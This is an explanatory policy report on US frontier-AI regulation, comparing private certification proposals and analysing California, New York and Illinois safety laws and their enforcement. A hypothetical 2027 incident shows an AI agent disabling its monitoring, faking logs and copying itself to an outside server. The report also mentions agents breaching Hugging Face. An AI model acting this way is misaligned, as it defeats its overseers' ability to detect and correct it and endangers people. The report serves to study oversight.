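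Courts can also adapt the law as new cases arise. A judge deals with an injury that has already happened, whereas a legislator writing an early AI law has to guess which injuries will occur. Ball accepts this advantage but lists several weaknesses. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement and so create no precedent. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

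Lawyers also have a reason to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had injured an American, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was mostly to blame.

Defenders of the courts can point out that states have fixed some of these problems before. After liability costs caused an insurance crisis in the 1980s, many states capped certain damages and required stronger scientific evidence. Ball agrees that the reforms made the system more predictable, and he would leave most harms from everyday uses of AI to the courts. He objects mainly to using lawsuits to govern how companies develop frontier models.

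### Delay and competition with China

Delaying a useful model postpones its benefits and could help China catch up. Ball writes that "every month matters" in AI development, and he worries that a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month.

However, China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has required some providers of generative AI services to assess their security and register their algorithms. Hadfield and Clark therefore reject the claim that the United States cannot regulate AI because China won't. But they also cite the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's rules mostly accommodate its industry and give the public little real protection. Advocates of a market-led system could reply with her argument.

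Even if Zhang is right, how far a safety rule sets a developer back depends on how long it delays a release. A week-long test does little harm, but a developer that has to wait a year for a licence could lose its lead, although it might also lose it through a serious accident.

### Many regulators instead of one

A mistake by a single national regulator affects every company. Ball compares such a regulator to a monopoly and asks why Americans, who value competition elsewhere, accept a monopoly in regulation. Companies and governments could compare the methods of several regulators and drop the methods that work badly.

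This argument is strong for ordinary harms but weaker for catastrophes. Suppose any regulator has a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. One regulator overseeing five developers would miss it 10% of the time. If five independent regulators each oversaw one developer, there would be a 41% chance that at least one missed it. Five regulators would therefore be much worse than one if a single model can cause the catastrophe.

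Advocates can reply that competition would produce better tests. In this example, competition would have to cut each regulator's chance of a mistake from 10% to about 2% to make the two systems equally safe.

### How private regulators would work

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed making companies buy regulation from competing private organisations. Unlike in self-regulation, the government would decide what the rules must achieve. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics, and Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy regulation under this system.

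Hadfield and Clark explain how this could reduce the risk of someone using a model to make a biological weapon. The government would first announce when it would license private testers and when developers would have to hire one. An expert group would then judge whether each tester's methods gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. Developers would choose an approved tester and pay it a fee. The experts would keep checking the testers' work and could replace this general goal with more precise measures as they learned more.

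Ball's 2025 proposal is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that met the standards would receive a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection from certain lawsuits.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the private bodies? | Each government where they operate | A federal or state commission of officials and outside experts |
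| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Who tests developers? | The private regulator they hire | The private body that certifies them |
| Who pays? | Developers pay fees, and governments fund oversight | Mainly private money, possibly including philanthropy |
| What happens to a lax private body? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and its developers lose their protection |

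The safe harbour would cover harm caused by someone misusing a model. If a terrorist used a certified company's model to make a pathogen, victims could not sue the company for ordinary negligence. They could still sue if the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

A company could still face other lawsuits, for example if its model escaped during internal use and harmed people, or if the company broke consumer protection law. The woman poisoned by her household assistant's cleaning advice could probably sue too, because nobody misused the assistant.

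In California, SB 813 proposed a similar exchange of certification for legal protection, and AB 1405 dealt with the registration of AI auditors.

### Stopping a race to the easiest certifier

Developers have an incentive to choose a cheap and lenient certifier. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, who is considering mandatory audits for his state, raised this conflict of interest at the December panel.

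Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure each regulator's results and withdraw its licence if they were poor. This could work well for self-driving cars, since the government would soon notice a regulator whose customers had too many crashes. It would work less well for mass-casualty attacks, because a lax regulator might have a perfect record until the first attack. The government would have to judge its methods instead.

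Hadfield and Clark also discuss two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to properly supervise the safety work it left to Boeing, and two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark find more encouraging lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's system of approved regulators for legal services.

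Ball would also punish a lax certifier's customers. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient certifier, and poor supervision lets one developer's model cause a disaster. The commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and both developers would lose their protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency.

That threat may be hard to carry out. If one body certified most frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market. But they acknowledge that an industry with only two or three companies could not support much competition between regulators, and frontier AI has few developers.

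Certifiers would also need experts, many of whom have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring experts to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. Rules like these would help, and a private system would reduce the government's need for technical staff, but the commission would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

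### The $600 billion estimate

Advocates of a single national standard often cite CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $39 billion on contracts and bring in another $561 billion in taxes through 2035.

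To estimate the savings on contracts, Wagener started with the $1.3 trillion he expected the government to spend on professional services such as consulting over the decade. He used a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumed that preemption would increase AI use by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3%, or $39 billion. He offered no evidence for the 20% increase. If AI use rose by 5% instead, the saving would be less than $10 billion.

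The tax estimate has a bigger problem. Penn Wharton researchers had projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener added this gain gradually to the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, which produced about $3.2 trillion in extra output over ten years. He assumed the government would collect 17.3% of that extra output in tax.

But the 1.5% is the projected effect of AI, and Wagener treated all of it as the effect of preemption. His calculation therefore assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to the forecast before 2036, though he claims only that state laws would delay "most" of the benefits. The extra tax would be about $281 billion if half of the gain depended on preemption, and $56 billion if a tenth did.

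Wagener called his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four leading forecasts of AI's economic impact. Using the lowest forecast makes his estimate of AI's total benefit cautious, but it does not show how much of that benefit state laws would prevent.

The figure also changed a great deal in six months. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), Wagener estimated savings of up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax. He used a more optimistic forecast, in which AI raised annual growth by 0.4 percentage points, but counted the same $120 billion gain every year. The November estimate used a lower growth forecast but produced almost three times as much tax, mainly because it let the gains build up from year to year.

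Neither estimate subtracts the value of harm that state laws might prevent. Inconsistent state laws probably impose costs, but Wagener did not measure them, so the $600 billion figure is not good evidence of their size.

### Where advocates disagree

The argument for many regulators conflicts with the argument for a single national standard. In December 2025, S&P Global (2025) listed Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce among the supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules. Thierer has also called for a pause, as has Alliance for the Future, the advocacy group that published *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*. Fiefia, a Republican, opposes broad preemption because states can test different policies and Congress can copy the ones that work, though he would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Ball would prefer a federal version of his proposal but designed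 it so that states could adopt it and let the same private bodies operate across state lines.

Preemption could also weaken the courts that a market-led system relies on. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 contained a clause meant to preserve civil liability. A critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the clause would not work and that AI companies would escape all accountability under state law.

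Advocates also disagree about whether developers should face lawsuits over misuse. Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company, even if the criminal made every call on its network. He fears that making developers pay for the misuse of AI would leave them responsible for nearly any harm, since intelligence plays a part in almost everything people do.

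The comparison is imperfect, because a phone company only carries a criminal's words while a chatbot may write them. A developer can also train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and can watch for suspicious users. Ball counts both among a frontier developer's responsibilities. He would encourage them through certification, and he points out that the law heavily regulates many of the industries it protects from lawsuits over misuse.

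How much the public would give up by trading lawsuits for audits depends on the size of the harm. A developer with $100 billion has little legal reason to take extra care against a $1 trillion attack even now, so the trade could make people safer if the audits are good. But the developer could pay the damages from a $50 billion cyberattack, and a full safe harbour would remove much of its financial reason to do more than its certifier required. As a possible compromise, Ball suggests ending the full protection once property damage passes a limit such as $500 million.

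## State laws on frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits if they agreed to outside audits. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required outside audits and also exposed developers to lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks.

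### California's SB 1047

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have kept small companies out of the law as computing became cheaper. A company that modified someone else's covered model would have taken on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations.

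Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown duty would have applied only to models the developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so a company that published its model's weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies.

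The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, much as negligence law does, but it would have let the attorney general enforce that duty. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum penalty would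 have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued that governments too often waited for a technology to do harm before acting. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

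OpenAI opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thought it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's lead in the industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried about its effect on university researchers and on developers who share their models openly, because these developers cannot control how others use their models.

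In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might become just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of where people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

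Newsom was right that the amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger. His complaint that the bill ignored where people use a model is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a terrorist who wants help making a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot. For other risks, it makes sense to have stricter rules for a model that helps hospitals choose treatments than for one that recommends films.

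### From reasonable care to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended more public information about frontier models, assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted most of these ideas, and Newsom signed it that September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no general duty to take reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, which state that safety will partly depend on it. The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, despite Newsom's earlier objection to regulating by size. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

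A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

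The developer decides which dangerous abilities to look for and what to do if it finds them. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This fixes a major weakness of the voluntary frameworks, though a developer can still weaken its own rules. It could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

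When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These confidential summaries matter because a model could escape or help someone steal its weights before the public knows it exists.

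SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Unlike the FTC, California's attorney general does not have to show that such a statement mattered to consumers.

The new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, and can sue if the company retaliates. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

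### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the release ban and the audit requirement and replaced much of the bill with text from California's law.

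The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still tougher than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York can also reject a developer's proposed schedule for reporting on internal risks, whereas California lets the developer choose.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement every two years. The statement identifies the company's main owners and the people officials should contact. This requirement resembles a licence, but the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe to meet it. Large developers also share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

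### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law borrows many of its main duties from the California and New York laws. Its most important addition is an annual audit of large developers, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

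The auditor must be independent and competent, and check that the developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

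Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls auditing developers a significant change from letting them report on themselves. An auditor could discover, for instance, that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, because the auditor checks only whether it follows its own rules, not whether its models are safe enough to release.

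OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators had amended it to address concerns, including some of Anthropic's, by clarifying what the audits should cover and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also added a clause stating that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue.

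### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| What large developers must publish | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
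| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle serious safety risks | None in the act | Yes, including an anonymous reporting channel |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
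| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Private right to sue | Only for employees who suffer retaliation | No | No |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley gives January 1, 2028 for the whole law, while Latham & Watkins gives 2027 for the law and 2028 for certain duties, including audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee, as going beyond California's protections, but California's SB 53 already requires both.

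The penalties in the California and New York acts apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents in both states, but neither act sets a fine for a company of that size that fails to report.

People injured by a model can still bring ordinary lawsuits, because the California and New York laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place.

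### California's two audit laws

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct way to buy a favourable audit, although a developer can still choose a lenient auditor.

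The enacted law also lacks the protection from lawsuits that SB 813 once offered to certified developers. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it was careful, and the victim could reply that the auditor missed an obvious danger.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. They must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general.

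BSA, a software industry group, argued that California was creating a separate system before national and international standards were ready, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported both the California and Illinois laws, though they would prefer national audit standards. BSA's concern is reasonable. Auditors will need some training and agreed methods before anyone can require useful audits, and Illinois will require audits a year before California's registry has to open.

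### An incident in March 2027

Suppose a large developer uses an AI agent internally to write software. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the agent's activity logs. By noon on Tuesday, the security team has good evidence that the agent switched off the monitoring system, wrote false log entries to hide this and copied itself to an outside server.

This probably counts as a critical safety incident under California's and New York's laws. Both definitions cover a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer's lawyers might dispute whether the risk was high enough.

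| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|
| Noon on Friday, March 5 | New York's AI oversight office |
| Noon on Friday, March 5 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| Wednesday, March 17 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. SB 53 does not define "discovers", so if the security team did not confirm what had happened until March 8, the developer might argue that it had until March 23 to report.

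California's form requires only the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same information. The developer can add more later.

If the escaped copy locks a hospital's computers on Wednesday morning and nurses cannot see which drugs their patients need, lives are in immediate danger, so the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A call to the FBI might satisfy this requirement in all three states, but the developer would still have to send each state its ordinary report.

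Neither the California nor the New York law requires the developer to warn the public or lets an official order the developer to switch the agent off. An official would need a court order under some other law to have it switched off. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, though each state will publish an annual summary without company names.

In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. New York's original bill had included unauthorised access to the weights on its own, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That rule was better for preventing catastrophes, because officials could have started looking for the thieves before anyone used the model in an attack.

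### How much a fine would hurt

California can seek at most $1 million for one violation, and the highest fine in New York or Illinois is $3 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $3 million in about 79 minutes.

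These fines are probably large enough to make a company publish a document or report an incident on time, since doing so costs little and being sued by a state is embarrassing. But they are far too small to make it keep an expensive promise. If a developer's framework included the $200 million precaution from the earlier example, the developer could skip it, pay California a $1 million fine and save $199 million. A prosecutor might find several violations, and neither California nor New York caps the total, but it would take 200 maximum fines in California to equal the cost of the precaution.

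SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger than SB 53's, but the state could have collected them only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine as soon as a developer breaks its framework, even if no harm has occurred. A law that combined this early enforcement with fines based on computing costs would give developers a much stronger reason to take precautions.

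Officials also have to discover a violation before they can punish it, which depends partly on how many technical staff they have.

### Whether one state can set national practice

California has unusual influence because many of the companies that SB 53 covers are headquartered there (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its own law to resemble SB 53, and Illinois copied much of the California law. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expected a strong "Sacramento effect", with more states following California on audits in 2027. Virginia and Connecticut have already set up working groups and pilot programmes.

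A state's disclosure law can benefit people elsewhere even if no other state copies it. People in Texas can read a framework published for California, and a developer would gain little by writing a different one for each state. Where the laws differ, it is often simplest to follow the strictest. A company that has to prepare an incident report for New York within 72 hours has little reason to take another 12 days to prepare one for California.

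SB 53's effect on developers' behaviour is harder to judge. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. The law mainly added a legal duty to publish a framework and follow it, which matters most for companies that had not published one or might have stopped.

Illinois's audits could have a greater effect on developers across the country, because none of the voluntary frameworks had to pass an annual inspection. Illinois auditors would examine company-wide procedures, and their results would be public. A developer could in theory leave Illinois to avoid the audit, but it would lose customers in a state of more than 12 million people.

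Other states have been less willing to regulate. Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader than California's, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It mainly targeted discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans was withdrawn in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

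## Whether state agencies can oversee frontier developers

A state law on frontier AI achieves little if officials cannot tell when a developer has broken it. California, New York and Illinois have given that work to their attorneys general and to agencies that mainly do other things, such as respond to wildfires or supervise insurers.

### What the work requires

| Task | Expertise | Access | Legal power |
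|---|---|---|---|
| Read a safety framework critically | Staff who know current testing methods and notice vague promises | The framework and its earlier versions | A law requiring publication |
| Judge an evaluation | AI researchers, plus biologists or security specialists for some tests | Full results, and ideally the model without its safeguards | Power to demand results or run tests |
| Receive and sort incident reports | Someone who can recognise an emergency at any hour | The report and a contact at the developer | A reporting duty and power to ask more |
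| Investigate | Investigators and software engineers | Logs, internal messages and employees | Subpoenas |
| Order a remedy | Engineers who can tell whether a repair worked | Continued access after the order | A statute or a court order |
| Litigate | Trial lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence that a court will admit | A right to sue |

A lawyer can notice that a developer skipped a test its framework promised, but recognizing that a test was too easy for the developer to pass probably takes experience running such tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30% of a set of laboratory biology problems and concludes that the model could not guide a novice. If the testers allowed one attempt at each problem, and every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, allowing five would raise the score to 83%. A reviewer would have to know to ask how many attempts the model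 got.

An attorney general can usually subpoena more information than the three state laws require developers to disclose, but someone must first suspect a violation.

### California's eleven posts

Governor Newsom's budget for the year starting in July 2026 included money to carry out SB 53. According to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would get two posts and $618,000 to set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries. Cal OES would get slightly more, three posts and $668,000, for a new law on rescuing pets during evacuations. The attorney general's department would get eight posts and $2.2 million for SB 53. In May, committee staff proposed approving both SB 53 requests.

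The AI posts would make up about one in 800 positions at the two agencies, based on totals in a March agenda from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. Legislators had passed SB 53 without an estimate of its cost to Cal OES, because late amendments came after the fiscal analysis.

Two people cannot staff an emergency line, because keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness. Cal OES runs a 24-hour warning centre, and it put the reporting portal on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so somebody could probably deal with an urgent report at night. But that person might know very little about an AI agent that had switched off its own monitoring, even if they knew a lot about ransomware.

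The eleventh post would go to the California Department of Technology, which also asked for $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. SB 53 requires the department to review the law's definitions every year, assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state, consult researchers and companies, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The department warned that it would miss that deadline without the money, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. One manager and some consultants could write a useful report but could not independently check the evaluations of several frontier developers.

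California is better prepared to litigate. As a rough comparison, the attorney general requested $1.1 million a year for two lawyers, a legal secretary and outside experts to work on illegal online gambling. That team would handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the eight people working on SB 53 could handle perhaps three to five cases at once, which seems reasonable for an industry with so few large developers.

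But each gambling case would cost the state about $1.7 million to $3.3 million, more than California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of SB 53. A dispute over an AI evaluation would probably need more expert witnesses than a gambling case. The attorney general might still sue to deter other developers, or because he had found several violations.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is also trying to hire or train more specialists. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) describes a proposal to make his department set up an AI team and report on its work every year. In February 2026, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* quotes his examples of unacceptable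 conduct: chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves. Staff who investigate those harms might not know how to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

### New York and Illinois prepare for 2027

New York was still hiring managers less than five months before its RAISE Act takes effect. On August 12, 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services posted *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), a notice for a job leading policy work under the act and managing the office's AI experts. The salary was $127,507 to $160,911, plus $4,000 for jobs around New York City. Applicants needed ten years' experience, including three in roles involving AI, though degrees could replace some of it. A matching notice, *Assistant Director for Operations,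 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), offered the same pay for managing systems, staff and contractors.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is about three and a half times the top of New York's salary range. The OpenAI job is more senior, so the comparison overstates the gap, but New York expects its assistant director to manage people who could also work for a developer. The department also does not sponsor visas, which rules out many AI researchers from abroad.

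Applications closed on September 17, leaving 15 weeks to interview candidates, get the governor's office to approve the appointments and prepare for the first reports. It is unclear how many technical staff the office had hired by December.

New York's office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This legal advantage may let it ask for more detail without waiting for new legislation. Davis Polk adds that the office can enforce some duties itself and leave others to the attorney general.

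The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer SB 315 in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The agency also oversees nuclear safety in the state and collects fees from reactor owners, so it has some experience supervising a dangerous technology at the industry's expense. But nuclear engineers cannot evaluate a language model, and the state's budget and staffing for the AI work are unclear.

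Illinois will rely more on outside auditors, who must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state therefore needs fewer specialists of its own, though it still needs some to check the audits.

### The enforcement record so far

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so New York and Illinois had no enforcement record under their frontier laws. Cal OES's reporting page does not list a count of incident reports, and McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the agency's annual summaries begin in 2027.

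A low number of incident reports would be hard to interpret. According to CalMatters (2025), only three of 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents, so many developers may have little practice at recognising incidents they should report.

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a level at which its framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

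OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

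A lawyer could interpret the framework, but deciding whether the model could work independently for long enough to need the safeguards requires technical knowledge. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. A state official would have to examine those tests, and perhaps run others, to challenge OpenAI's conclusion. The Midas Project made a more indirect argument, pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

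The allegation seems serious enough to investigate. If vague wording protects a developer, SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. But the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI broke the law, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak evidence that developers complied. Investigations can stay secret for months or years, and the eight posts in Newsom's budget were for a fiscal year that began almost five months after the allegation. The state may also have investigated the allegation and found no violation, or never investigated it.

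States have acted more visibly under older laws. In January 2026, Bonta ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent. In June, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on many topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of hacking tests that had led to the breach. None of their 15 states had a law like SB 53, so they cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. They took their facts from news reports and what the two companies had published, which shows how little a state may know about a developer before it starts investigating. The states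 would need a court order to compel OpenAI to stop the tests.

Bonta opened his own investigation of the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He had unusual influence over OpenAI because the company had needed his approval to restructure in 2025. In return for that approval, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. California has this power because a charity controlled OpenAI, and the state could not obtain the same terms from an ordinary corporation.

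### What financial and air regulators needed

New York's Department of Financial Services has learned to supervise a technical subject before. Its cybersecurity regulation, in effect since March 2017, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to assess their risks, appoint a security chief, test their defences and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also certify each year that they complied or explain where they fell short.

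The department set up a cybersecurity division in 2019 and brought its first charges in July 2020, against First American, a title insurer whose website had exposed customers' documents. First American settled for $1 million in November 2023. Penalties later grew, and in November 2024 the car insurer Geico agreed to pay New York $9.75 million after hackers stole drivers' licence numbers.

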